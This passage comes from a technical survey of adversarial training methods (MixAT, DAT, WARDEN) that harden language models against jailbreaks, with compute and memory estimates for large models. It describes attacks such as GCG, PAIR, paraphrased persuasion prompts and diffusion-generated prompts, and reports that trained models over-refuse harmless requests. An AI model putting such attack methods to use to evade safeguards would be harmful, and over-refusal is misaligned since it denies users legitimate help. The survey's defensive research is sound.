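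Several groups have therefore tried to make the training prompts more varied. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) observes that jailbreak prompts follow a different distribution from safety-training data, and trains a series of models to write prompts that fill the gap. In *TRIDENT* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was safer after training on many jailbreak tactics than after training on the same requests under a single tactic. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most new jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills, and they train on varied combinations of those skills. Training a model to write the attacks doesn't guarantee variety, because an attacker trained alone can settle on one tactic, as happened in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025).

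However, training on varied text doesn't replace training against a strong attack. The paraphrase-trained Zephyr-7B described earlier resisted new paraphrases, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests.

### MixAT: embedding attacks on paraphrased requests

MixAT, the method that *MIXAT* introduces, runs the embedding attack on a paraphrase of the harmful request. For a request $x$, the set of permitted attacks is

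$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains the paraphrases that another language model writes using the 40 persuasion strategies, and $\delta$ is the change to their embeddings. A mixing parameter $\alpha$ sets how often this happens. Each training batch uses paraphrases with probability $\alpha$ and the plain requests with probability $1-\alpha$, and both get the embedding attack. The default is $\alpha=0.5$, with 10 search steps and an epsilon of 0.075. The loss has the same toward, away and utility terms as CAT.

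The team also tested DualAT, a variant that alternates the two kinds of attack. With probability $\alpha$, DualAT trains on an unperturbed paraphrase, and otherwise on a plain request with an embedding attack. An embedding attack can move a prompt only a short distance, so DualAT explores the area around the plain request but not around each paraphrase, as MixAT does.

The extreme values of $\alpha$ separate the contributions most clearly. The team trained Zephyr-7B and counted the share of 40 requests on which at least one of seven attacks worked:

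- Plain requests with embedding attacks left 75% of the requests open.
- Paraphrases without embedding attacks left 77.5% open.
- Paraphrases with embedding attacks left 12.5% open.

Neither ingredient alone improved this worst-case measure much, so both explanations of the failures seem to be partly right. Between $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.9, MixAT beat DualAT at eight of the nine settings, averaging 14% against DualAT's 38%.

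The best value of $\alpha$ is less clear. MixAT's figure was 5% at $\alpha=0.6$ and 20% at $\alpha=0.7$, but the jump is probably due to the small test. With $\alpha=1$, 7.5% of undisguised harmful requests worked, because the model had never trained on that kind. A value near 0.5 avoids this problem.

### MixAT on larger models

The table shows the results with the default settings. XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that can sound harmful, measures over-refusal. MT-Bench scores are out of 100.

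| Model | At least one attack, before → after | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% → 52.5% | 99% → 55% | 52.5 → 52.8 | 60 → 52 |
| Zephyr-7B | 100% → 15% | 99% → 74% | 56.2 → 55.8 | 61 → 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% → 25% | 98% → 40% | 60.8 → 59.1 | 73 → 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 12.5% | 94% → 59% | 64.0 → 63.4 | 75 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% → 15% | 99% → 40% | 77.7 → 75.6 | 85 → 62 |
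| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% → 7.5% | 99% → 47% | 81.1 → 80.7 | 85 → 70 |

The largest model ended up the most robust. Attacks still succeeded on only three of the 40 requests, all three with GCG and at most one with PAIR as well. The recipe worked less well on Mistral 7B, where GCG still succeeded on 40% of requests and PAIR on 25%.

MixAT made the models less useful, although their multiple-choice scores barely changed. Five of the six models refused at least 40% of the harmless XSTest requests, and MT-Bench scores fell by 7 to 23 points. Over-refusal also varied with the random seed. Three Zephyr-7B models whose training differed only in the seed answered 63%, 74% and 88% of the XSTest requests, though they were equally robust. A developer would therefore need to compare several seeds to tell whether a change of settings had reduced over-refusal.

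MixAT trains low-rank adapters, so a developer can also adjust the model without retraining by multiplying the adapters' contribution to the weights by a constant. On Zephyr-7B, constants between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness, and constants above 1 led to heavy over-refusal.

The 40 requests are a small sample. Against the MixAT version of Zephyr-7B, none of five attacks worked on any of the 40, but at least one worked on 6.7% of all 240 HarmBench test requests that don't involve copyright. This larger test left out GCG, which would have taken six days per model on one A100.

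### What MixAT costs

Training Qwen2.5-32B with MixAT took 5 hours 15 minutes on two H200 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $53. CAT took 11 hours 20 minutes on the same hardware. MixAT saves money because it makes fewer weight updates, 300 compared with CAT's 760. Its average time per update was 1.2 to 1.7 times CAT's across four models, probably because paraphrases are longer than plain requests. The shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's robustness, since the run on plain requests that left 75% open had the same length.

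Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the attacked examples multiplied the training time by about eight. The share of requests open to at least one attack fell from 25% to 15% on Llama 3 8B and from 15% to 5% on Qwen2.5-14B, a drop of four requests out of 40 in each case. The team considered the gain marginal and the extra training time too high in practice. The improvement was mostly against GCG itself, whose success rate on Llama 3 fell from 22.5% to 2.5%, so GCG examples make most sense for a developer whose threat model includes attackers who can run GCG.

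### DAT: sampling prompts from a diffusion model

MixAT's variety comes from 40 human-written strategies. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues published in February 2026, is meant to sample from the whole range of prompts that would naturally lead to a harmful answer.

An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt and can't easily work backwards. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so it can produce a prompt to fit a given answer. DAT uses this ability as follows:

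1. Take the opening of a harmful answer for each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set.
2. Hide the prompt and let LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, fill in 1,000 different versions of it.
3. Run every version on the model to be trained, score the replies for harmfulness, and keep the 16 most effective prompts. This gives 1,600 in total.
4. Train on those prompts with embedding attacks on top, using toward and away terms and a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests.

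The harmful answers come from a fixed dataset, so the diffusion model adds variety only to the prompts.

A theorem supports the idea. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value that the worst-case loss can take. Let $\eta$ be the total variation distance between the real prompts for a harmful answer and the sampled ones, averaged over harmful answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. The average worst-case loss on real prompts, $R_{\text{real}}$, and on sampled prompts, $R_{\text{sampled}}$, then satisfy

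$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{sampled}}|\le 2M\eta$$

With $M=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, for example, the two can differ by at most 1. A more faithful generator gives a tighter guarantee.

In practice the guarantee is loose at best. Nobody has measured $\eta$ for LLaDA. Developers usually filter harmful material out of pretraining data, so a diffusion model may sample prompts for harmful answers unreliably, as *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) points out. Keeping only the 16 best prompts changes the distribution again. The theorem also needs a bounded loss, but Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that would have bounded it.

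### How far DAT closes the gap

The table gives attack success rates on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, a different collection of harmful requests from the one used in training. The scrambling attack tries 1,000 versions of each request with random character changes, such as shuffling the letters inside words or switching capitals. The "any attack" column also includes 1,000 repeated tries of the plain request.

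| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambling | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| | Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |
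| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| | CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 39% |
| | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46% |

DAT's worst-case figure on Llama 3 is less than half of MixAT's, and DAT does even better on Qwen. However, its whole advantage is on the diffusion prompts, which come from the same kind of generator as DAT's training prompts. On the other attacks, the two methods are about equal. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense requests and translations as the failures that motivate their work but tested neither, so they have not shown that DAT covers the ways people reword requests.

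MixAT's 77% on the diffusion test is still a real weakness, whatever the cause. The test uses harmful behaviours from a separate benchmark, and its prompts transferred between models much better than GCG strings. Anyone can download a diffusion model and generate such prompts without access to the target's weights.

The row without embedding attacks shows the same pattern as MixAT's experiments. Training Llama 3 on diffusion prompts alone protected it against other diffusion prompts, but scrambling still worked on 88% of behaviours.

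Training on more diffusion prompts per behaviour blocked more diffusion attacks, but the quality of the prompts mattered even more. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour blocked diffusion attacks on 46% of behaviours, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts and 39% for the 16 least effective.

Hu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training prompts must come from the natural distribution of harmful prompts. A simpler reading is that the model learned little from refusing the discarded prompts because they didn't work even on the undefended model. The filter selects for strength as well as coverage, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

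They report no training times. Training used 20 search steps per example on Llama 3 and 40 on Qwen, which by the rule of thumb comes to $126N$ and $246N$ FLOPs per token, compared with $66N$ for MixAT. Filtering also takes compute, because the target model has to answer about 100,000 candidate prompts. If each prompt and its reply total 500 tokens, this takes about $10^8N$ FLOPs. The adversarial updates on Llama 3 (six passes over 1,600 prompts of up to 128 tokens) take at most about $1.5\times10^8N$. A developer with a very large model could try filtering on a smaller one, since the prompts transfer well, but nobody has tested whether the results would be as good.

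### WARDEN: more weight for harder examples

WARDEN, Zhang and Birrell's method from May 2026, leaves the attacks unchanged but gives more weight to harmful examples that still break the model. CAT, CAPO and MixAT instead average the loss over all the harmful examples in a batch, so these examples have little influence when they are rare.

An f-divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. WARDEN uses the best-known one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a batch of $n$ examples with weights $Q_i$ that add up to 1, the divergence from equal weights is $\sum_i Q_i\log(nQ_i)$. WARDEN considers every set of weights whose divergence is at most a radius $r$, and trains against the worst of them. A small penalty $\kappa$ on the divergence keeps the calculation stable. The worst-case weights have a simple form:

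$$Q_i=\frac{e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/(\lambda+\kappa)}}$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weights favour high losses. An example with invented losses shows the effect, using $r=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.1$:

1. Four attacked examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Equal weights of 25% give an average of 1.5.
2. WARDEN looks for the $\lambda$ at which the divergence equals the radius. Here $\lambda$ is about 2.06.
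3. The hard example gets a weight of 46%, and the other three get 18% each. The weighted loss is 1.91, and the hard example contributes almost twice as much to the update as before.

With a radius of 0.5, the hard example would get 73% of the weight, and the model would learn little from the rest of the batch. This fits Zhang and Birrell's experiments on Mistral 7B with CAPO, where a radius of about 0.1 worked best and larger values made the model easier to attack.

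WARDEN's performance also depends on how it sets $\lambda$. In the same experiments, solving for $\lambda$ in each batch gave an average attack success rate of 20.6%, compared with 36.9% when $\lambda$ was learned gradually. Fixing $\lambda$ at 5 gave 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% for CAPO without reweighting.

The averages below cover four attacks (plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG) on 40 requests. WARDEN solves for $\lambda$ in every batch, except with MixAT, where it learns $\lambda$.

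| Model | Base method | Average attack success, without → with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

WARDEN helped most where many attacks still succeeded against the base method. On Zephyr-7B, though, the CAPO model stopped answering half of the harmless requests, so over-refusal may explain much of its gain.

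The smaller gains are hard to distinguish from chance. The released CAT version of Llama 3 had an average of 1.3%, and Zhang and Birrell's retrained copy had 6.3%, so retraining alone made a bigger difference than WARDEN did on that model. In the MixAT row, they compared their newly trained model with the released one, and the whole improvement comes from three requests in the GCG test.

Reweighting adds only a short calculation on a handful of loss values. Zhang and Birrell describe the total computation as comparable to that of the base methods but give no timings. GPUs that split a batch would have to share their losses before computing the weights. The bigger limitation is that WARDEN can emphasise only attacks already in the batch, and Zhang and Birrell acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee robustness to very different ones. They didn't test WARDEN against paraphrases or PAIR, which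 would have shown this problem.

### Comparing the three methods

Hu and colleagues compared DAT with MixAT, and Zhang and Birrell added WARDEN to MixAT, but nobody has compared DAT with WARDEN or combined the two.

| | MixAT | DAT | WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Starting prompts, through paraphrases | Starting prompts, through a diffusion model | Weight of each example |
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters | 14 billion | 8 billion |
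| Requests in the main test | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| FLOPs per attacked token | $66N$ | $126N$ to $246N$ | Same as the base method |
| Published training times | Yes | No | No |

Attack success rates from different papers aren't comparable. When Llama 3 8B was trained using MixAT with GCG examples, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests in the MixAT paper's tests and 77% in Hu's, which added diffusion prompts. The baselines for harmless requests also differ. Before adversarial training, Llama 3 8B answered 98% of XSTest requests in one paper and 66% in the other, so a score of 46% after training is a drop of about half from the first baseline and less than a third from the second.

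### Which to try first

With a fixed budget, MixAT without GCG examples is the best starting point. It has results on the largest models and published costs, and its paraphrases add very little to the cost. The past-tense experiment suggests also training on paraphrases in other tenses and languages, and on harmless requests in the same forms to limit over-refusal.

The next step is to attack the trained model with diffusion prompts. If many succeed, as Hu's results suggest they will, the developer can add filtered diffusion prompts to the training set. MixAT and DAT both apply an embedding attack on top of a text prompt, so adding these prompts would require little change to the training loop. Nobody has published results for this mixture, so it needs a pilot run.

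If a few training examples keep a high loss, WARDEN takes little enough compute to include in that pilot, provided the developer checks over-refusal each time. GCG examples should come last, because the same compute would cover about seven more MixAT runs with different seeds, settings or prompts.

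## Running the training loop on very large models

The 32-billion-parameter model in the MixAT experiments trained on two GPUs, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran their latent attacks on one GPU. Published recipes therefore give little guidance on models that need many GPUs. A budget for a dense 70-billion-parameter model, in which every token uses every weight, shows which limits a developer would meet first.

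### A compute budget for 70 billion parameters

Suppose the developer has 500 million tokens of adversarial data. At 256 tokens per example, that is about two million examples, far more than in the published runs described so far.

The search takes ten steps per example. An attack step needs no gradients for the weights, so it costs $4N$ FLOPs per token instead of $6N$. With one ordinary update at $6N$, the bill is

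$$10\times 4ND+6ND=46\times(7\times10^{10})\times(5\times10^{8})\approx1.6\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take $6.3\times10^{24}$ FLOPs, about 3,900 times as much as the adversarial run. If each GPU sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's theoretical peak, that run takes about 1,100 GPU-hours, or 17 to 18 hours on 64 GPUs.

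The estimate leaves out harmless data. At CAT's ratio of seven harmless examples to one harmful, this data would add 3.5 billion tokens and $1.5\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, nearly doubling the total compute. The estimate also assumes short prompts, for which attention adds little compute.

Finally, it assumes that the code switches off weight gradients during the search. If it doesn't, the cost rises to the $66ND$ used in earlier estimates. A worse problem is that PyTorch adds new gradients to those already stored. Because the search optimises for the harmful answer, its weight gradients will push the model towards that answer unless the code clears them before the update.

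### What a text search would add

Multiplying this budget by 729, the highest published ratio between R2D2 and a continuous method, gives $1.2\times10^{24}$ FLOPs, nearly a fifth of pretraining. But that ratio probably overstates the difference, for the reasons given earlier, and other ways of estimating the cost give much smaller bills:

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the continuous budget | FLOPs | Share of pretraining |
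|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in a whole run, from Sheshadri and colleagues | 729 | $1.2\times10^{24}$ | 19% |
| R2D2's passes per example, converted to FLOPs | 112 | $1.8\times10^{23}$ | 2.9% |
| GPU-hours in a whole run, from Sheshadri and colleagues | 36 | $5.8\times10^{22}$ | 0.9% |
| FLOPs per training step on an 8-billion-parameter classifier | 22 | $3.6\times10^{22}$ | 0.6% |

The last row comes from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, which spreads the compute for the search over many training examples. The second row fits this budget best because both methods attack the same number of tokens there. At 2.9% of pretraining, the run would take about 125,000 GPU-hours. A frontier developer could do that once, but probably not for every setting it wants to try.

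In the classifier experiments, weight updates took less than 3% of R2D2's FLOPs. Making the updates more efficient would therefore save almost no compute. A developer who wants to train on text attacks has to shorten the search for them, reuse the attacks it finds, or run the search on a smaller model.

### Memory for the weights and optimiser

Continuous attacks need little compute by comparison, but the model still has to fit in memory. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source guide to training on GPU clusters, counts 16 bytes per parameter for ordinary training. The weights and gradients take 2 bytes each, a 32-bit copy of the weights takes 4, and the Adam optimiser's running averages take 8. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the gradients adds another 4. DeepSeek used 32-bit gradients for DeepSeek-V3 to keep training stable, according to *Memory*, a case study of that model.

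The table applies these figures to a model with 70 billion parameters. The adapter columns assume that the adapters add 2.1% to the model's parameter count, as in the LAT runs of *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, which trained rank-64 adapters on every attention and feedforward projection.

| Stored item | All weights trained | Adapters on a 16-bit model | Adapters on a 4-bit model |
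|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 140 GB | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Gradients, precise copy and optimiser | 980 GB | none | none |
| Adapters with their training state | none | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| Frozen reference model | 140 GB | none | none |
| Total | 1,260 GB | 164 GB | 59 GB |
| GPUs with 80 GB needed | 16 | 3 | 1 |

With 32-bit gradients, the first total rises to 1,540 GB, or 20 GPUs. None of these totals includes activations.

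Losses that compare the trained model with the original, such as CAPO or a penalty on changed answers, require a reference model. With adapters, the reference model takes no extra memory, because switching the adapters off restores the original model. CAPO could also avoid a second copy when training all the weights. Its reference model runs only on clean prompts, so the developer can run it once beforehand and store two numbers per example. A penalty on the full next-token distribution is harder to precompute because it requires much more storage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, 3.5 billion harmless tokens would need 350 terabytes.

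Large runs usually split each batch into micro-batches and add up their gradients before updating the weights. Those gradients have to stay in memory until the update (see *Memory*). In adversarial training, each micro-batch needs its own search, so 140 to 280 GB of gradients would sit unused through most of the loop. With adapters, the gradients take up only a few gigabytes.

### Activations during the search

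A backward pass needs many of the numbers that the forward pass computed. For a model with $L$ layers, width $h$ and $a$ attention heads, *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* estimates their size in bytes as

$$L\,s\,b\,h\left(34+\frac{5as}{h}\right)$$

for a batch of $b$ examples with $s$ tokens each. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 heads, a single example of 1,024 tokens takes about 50 GB. FlashAttention, a standard technique that recomputes attention scores instead of storing them, removes the second term and leaves about 23 GB. A document of 32,768 tokens, which an AI agent might well read, would still take 730 GB.

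The code can discard each attack step's activations once it has computed the gradient for the perturbation, so ten steps do not need ten times this memory. The perturbation is small, about 134 MB for four layers and 1,024 tokens at 32-bit precision.

The measurements in *MIXAT* support this. Training Qwen2.5-32B on paraphrases alone used 182 GB of memory, and adding the embedding attack raised this to 198 GB. For Zephyr-7B, memory use rose from 43 to 47 GB, but for a 14-billion-parameter model it fell slightly. The MixAT run for Zephyr-7B used 52 GB on a single H200, although the model's 4-bit weights need only about 3.5 GB. Once the weights are frozen and compressed, activations and working memory probably account for most of the total.

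The target-free method from Chen, Wang and colleagues is an exception, because it searches for 64 perturbations at once.

### Activation checkpointing

Activation checkpointing saves memory by storing activations at only a few points in the network and recomputing the rest from the nearest saved point during the backward pass. Recomputing everything adds about one forward pass, or $2N$ FLOPs per token. This raises the compute for an ordinary update from $6N$ to $8N$, an increase of a third. An attack step computes no weight gradients, so it starts at $4N$ and rises to $6N$, an increase of half. The compute budget for the 70-billion-parameter model grows from $46ND$ to $68ND$, or $2.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, which is still less than 0.04% of pretraining compute.

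The published runs were too small to test how checkpointing and multi-GPU training interact with latent attacks, so we can only infer the problems from how the techniques work. Code for latent attacks often adds the perturbation through a hook, a function attached to a layer to change the layer's output. If the code removes the hook after the forward pass, checkpointing recomputes the layer without the perturbation. The gradients then don't match the original forward pass, and the program may give no error because all the arrays have the right shape. The hook should stay in place, with the same perturbation, until the backward pass ends. Random operations such as dropout must also repeat exactly during recomputation.

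### Splitting the model across GPUs

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. Attacks on separate examples are independent, so the GPUs need to exchange gradients only for the weight update. But a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on one GPU during training.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) gives each GPU a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A GPU collects a layer's missing weights from the others before using the layer and discards them afterwards. An ordinary update sends about three times the size of the model over the network, since the weights are collected once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and the gradients are then combined. Each attack step should require collecting the weights twice more, so a ten-step search raises the traffic from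 3 to 23 model sizes. Compute rises by the same factor, from $6N$ to $46N$.

Small batches make this traffic harder to overlap with computation. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives 4 to 60 million tokens as typical for a pretraining batch, while an adversarial batch of 64 examples with 256 tokens each has only 16,384. With 64 GPUs, each GPU gets 256 tokens, and a forward pass takes about 0.09 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Collecting 140 GB of weights takes 0.35 seconds even at 400 GB per second, so the GPUs would be idle about three quarters of the time.

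Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across GPUs, which exchange partial results instead of weights. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* reports large slowdowns when a group of GPUs working this way grows beyond the eight in a typical machine, but eight are enough for a 70-billion-parameter model. Its frozen 16-bit weights would take 17.5 GB on each GPU, leaving most of an 80 GB GPU for activations. Several machines could then run attacks on different examples and share only the adapter gradients. This looks like the most practical layout for a model of this size, although it needs a pilot run.

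Perturbations need care in this layout, because the GPUs in a group may hold complete vectors, partial sums or slices:

- If every GPU holds the full residual stream, all of them must add the same perturbation. Different random starting points would leave them working on different inputs.
- If the code adds a perturbation to partial results before eight GPUs sum them, the sum contains it eight times.
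- If each GPU holds a slice of every vector, the code has to combine the squared lengths before applying the perturbation bound. Eight GPUs that each limit their own slice to epsilon could together produce a perturbation of $\sqrt8\,\epsilon$, or 2.8 times the limit.
- If each GPU holds complete vectors for some of the tokens, it can apply a separate bound to each token without communicating.

Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different GPUs, so the four layers that Sheshadri and colleagues attack could be on four machines. Each layer's perturbation has its own bound, so each machine can adjust its own. However, each attack step on an example has to wait until the previous one has gone forward and back through the whole pipeline. The machines can process other examples in the meantime, but only if the scheduler lets examples be at different steps of the attack.

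All these errors could make the attack too strong, too weak or wrong without stopping the run. A developer can catch them by running a small model with the same prompt and perturbation on one GPU and on several, with checkpointing on and off. The losses and the gradients with respect to the perturbation should match up to rounding.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models use a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of the many blocks of weights in a layer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. By the same formula, adversarial training on 500 million tokens would take about $8.5\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, roughly half as much as the dense model. But its 16-bit weights alone take up 1.3 terabytes, and full training at 16 bytes per parameter takes nearly 11 terabytes, so memory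 is an even tighter limit.

Routing probably affects the attack as well, though this too is inference from how such models work. A perturbation can change which experts a token reaches. The gradient describes the effect of small changes under the current routing and carries little information about when the routing will switch, so the search may miss damaging perturbations that lie just past a switch. An attack might also send too many tokens to the same experts, slowing the run or, in systems that limit each expert's load, causing some tokens to skip those experts. With checkpointing, the recomputed pass has to choose the same experts as the original pass. The developer should log how often the attack changes the routing and how evenly it uses the experts.

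### Documented instabilities

Researchers have had trouble with adversarial training even on small models. Sheshadri and colleagues tried combining R2D2 with LAT, but training was unstable and they left the combination for future work. Yu and colleagues had memory and stability problems when they applied R2D2 to Gemma-7B, so they reported no result for it. Neither group explains what caused the problems.

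In the classifier experiments with R2D2, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and the batch size to half for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the models with 1.4 and 3 billion parameters, to stop accuracy on ordinary inputs from collapsing. Settings that work on a small pilot may therefore fail on the full model.

*MIXAT* reports difficulty with LAT on Zephyr-7B. With ordinary training on harmless answers, the MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, close to chance, and at least one attack still worked on 52.5% of requests. With a penalty for changing the original model's answers, MMLU was 55.4%, but at least one attack worked on 97.5% of requests. On Llama 3 8B, attacks worked on 40% of requests for the LAT model that Sheshadri's group released, and on 67.5% for the model the *MIXAT* team trained with the public code.

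Tuning could easily take more compute than the final run. Trying 20 settings on the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 22,000 GPU-hours, not counting testing. Saving the model often and checking how each saved version responds to harmless requests would at least let the developer stop a failing run early.

### What adapters and quantisation save

Low-rank adapters save memory but little compute. Gradients must still be backpropagated through the frozen layers to reach the adapters, so an update takes about $4N$ operations per token instead of $6N$. With a ten-step search, the total falls from $46ND$ to $44ND$, a 4% reduction.

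The effect of adapters on robustness is less clear. In the classifier experiments, GCG succeeded against 2% of examples on Llama 3.1 8B after LAT with all weights trained, and against 8% after CAT with adapters. On Qwen2.5-3B, the rates were 10% and 35%. But the two methods also attacked different parts of the network and used different settings, so the gap may not come from the adapters. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes adapter variants that other researchers designed for robustness, including one with an extra normalisation step. MixAT's results show that ordinary adapters can provide substantial robustness in models with up to 32 billion parameters, though training all the weights might do better.

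Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. The *MIXAT* team compared 4-bit and unquantised versions of Zephyr-7B, measuring the share of 40 requests on which at least one attack worked:

| Weights in training | Weights in testing | CAT, at least one attack | MixAT, at least one attack | MixAT, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 67.5% | 15% | 55.8% |
| Unquantised | 4-bit | 87.5% | 15% | 56.3% |
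| Unquantised | Unquantised | 90% | 22.5% | 57.9% |

The 4-bit models were slightly less capable and appeared harder to attack. However, the difference for MixAT was only three requests, and results for CAT varied widely between repeated tests. In three tests of one CAT model, at least one attack worked on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests, respectively.

The table also leaves out the case that matters most to a developer short of memory, which is training adapters on 4-bit weights and then using them with the unquantised model. The adapters would have learned to correct a slightly different model from the one they are used with. Whatever the training format, the developer should run the attacks on the exact version that users will get.

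### Fewer attack steps

Reducing the search from ten steps to one would cut the budget from $46ND$ to $10ND$. However, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* notes that one-step training of image classifiers suffers from catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its robustness to longer searches. Later methods reduce the problem by penalising unstable gradients or changing how the attack takes its step.

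Another approach, FreeAT, uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. It repeats this several times on the same examples, so the perturbation grows stronger while the model learns. The compute per pass is $6N$, but every pass updates the weights. YOPO runs the full network only occasionally. Because a change to the input acts first through the first layer, it updates the perturbation in between with an approximation based on that layer alone.

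These methods come from image research, and their compute savings may not carry over to chat models. The one-step result on Gemma 2B described earlier is encouraging, but GCG was the only attack tested. A pilot should attack the model with a longer search at regular intervals. If one-step attacks keep failing while ten-step attacks begin to succeed, the model is overfitting to the one-step attack.

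ReFAT, which has no search, costs about $7N$ per token, or $2.5\times10^{20}$ FLOPs for this budget, at the price of a narrower attack.

### Searching on a smaller surrogate

The classifier paper, from July 2026, reduces the compute needed for both parts of LAT. It freezes the model and trains a small correction to the hidden activations, and it searches for perturbations on a trimmed copy of the model called a surrogate.

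The correction uses a technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). For a hidden vector $h$, it computes

$$h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ define a small set of directions. ReFT replaces the part of $h$ along those directions with values learned through $W$ and $b$, and leaves the rest unchanged. It trains 0.007% to 0.02% as many parameters as the model has.

Correcting only the final token protected the model poorly, because attention carries the effects of an attack from one token to others. Widening the correction to the last 20 tokens cut GCG's success rate on Pythia-1.4B from 61% to 26%. Applying the correction near the end of the network also worked poorly.

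To build the surrogate, the team removes a quarter of the neurons in the feedforward blocks, which hold most of the model's weights. It keeps those with the highest scores on

$$s_j=\sum\left|a_j\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\ell$ is the loss, summed over tokens in ordinary training examples. A high score means that the neuron is active and that changing it would affect the loss. Each training step then searches for a perturbation on the surrogate, applies it to the full model and updates only the correction.

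The choice of which neurons to remove matters a great deal. In a test on film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded against 26% of examples when the search used the full model and 33% when it used the surrogate. The rate was 95% when the team removed the same number of neurons at random. It was 89% when they removed half of the neurons by score, because the perturbations no longer worked well on the full model.

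| Model | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, surrogate method | Reported saving in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 33% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 15% | 16% |

The new method was less robust on all three models. The small saving on Llama may be an accounting error, because the paper's formula gives the reported cost only if no neurons were removed from the surrogate. With a quarter of them removed, the saving would be about 29%.

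Reducing FLOPs also doesn't reduce training time proportionally. On Qwen2.5-3B, each step took only 13% less time, which the team attributes to fixed overhead such as launching operations on the GPU. Peak memory fell much more, from 56 to 15 GB.

The tests covered classifiers, used 100 examples and ran GCG for only ten rounds, so they don't show how well a chat model would withstand jailbreaks. Results also varied between tasks. On spam detection, GCG's success rate was 8% with the surrogate method and 29% with LAT. On a task with prompts of 12 to 20 tokens, it was 52% with the surrogate method and 88% with LAT, but only 4% with R2D2.

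For the 70-billion-parameter model, removing a quarter of the feedforward neurons would cut the search compute by about a fifth and total compute by about 17%. If the surrogate needs its own copy of the weights, that copy would take about 112 GB, which isn't worth the savings when memory is the tighter limit. The small trainable correction is therefore the more useful part of the method for continuous attacks. A surrogate could save far more in a text search, where scoring candidates takes nearly all the compute, but the team tested it only on hidden-layer perturbations.

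## Predicting large-model results from small-model experiments

To avoid most of the tuning on a very large model, a developer can experiment on small models and extend the trend, usually with a power law:

$$B(N)=a\,N^{\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $B$ is the training compute needed to bring the attack success rate down to a fixed target. On a graph with logarithmic axes, $B$ plotted against $N$ is a straight line with slope $\alpha$. A model ten times as large needs ten times the compute if $\alpha$ is 1, and about three times the compute if $\alpha$ is 0.5.

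For pretraining, Kaplan and colleagues found that such lines hold over many orders of magnitude. There is much less data on adversarial training, and most of it comes from experiments by Howe and colleagues.

### How the experiments worked

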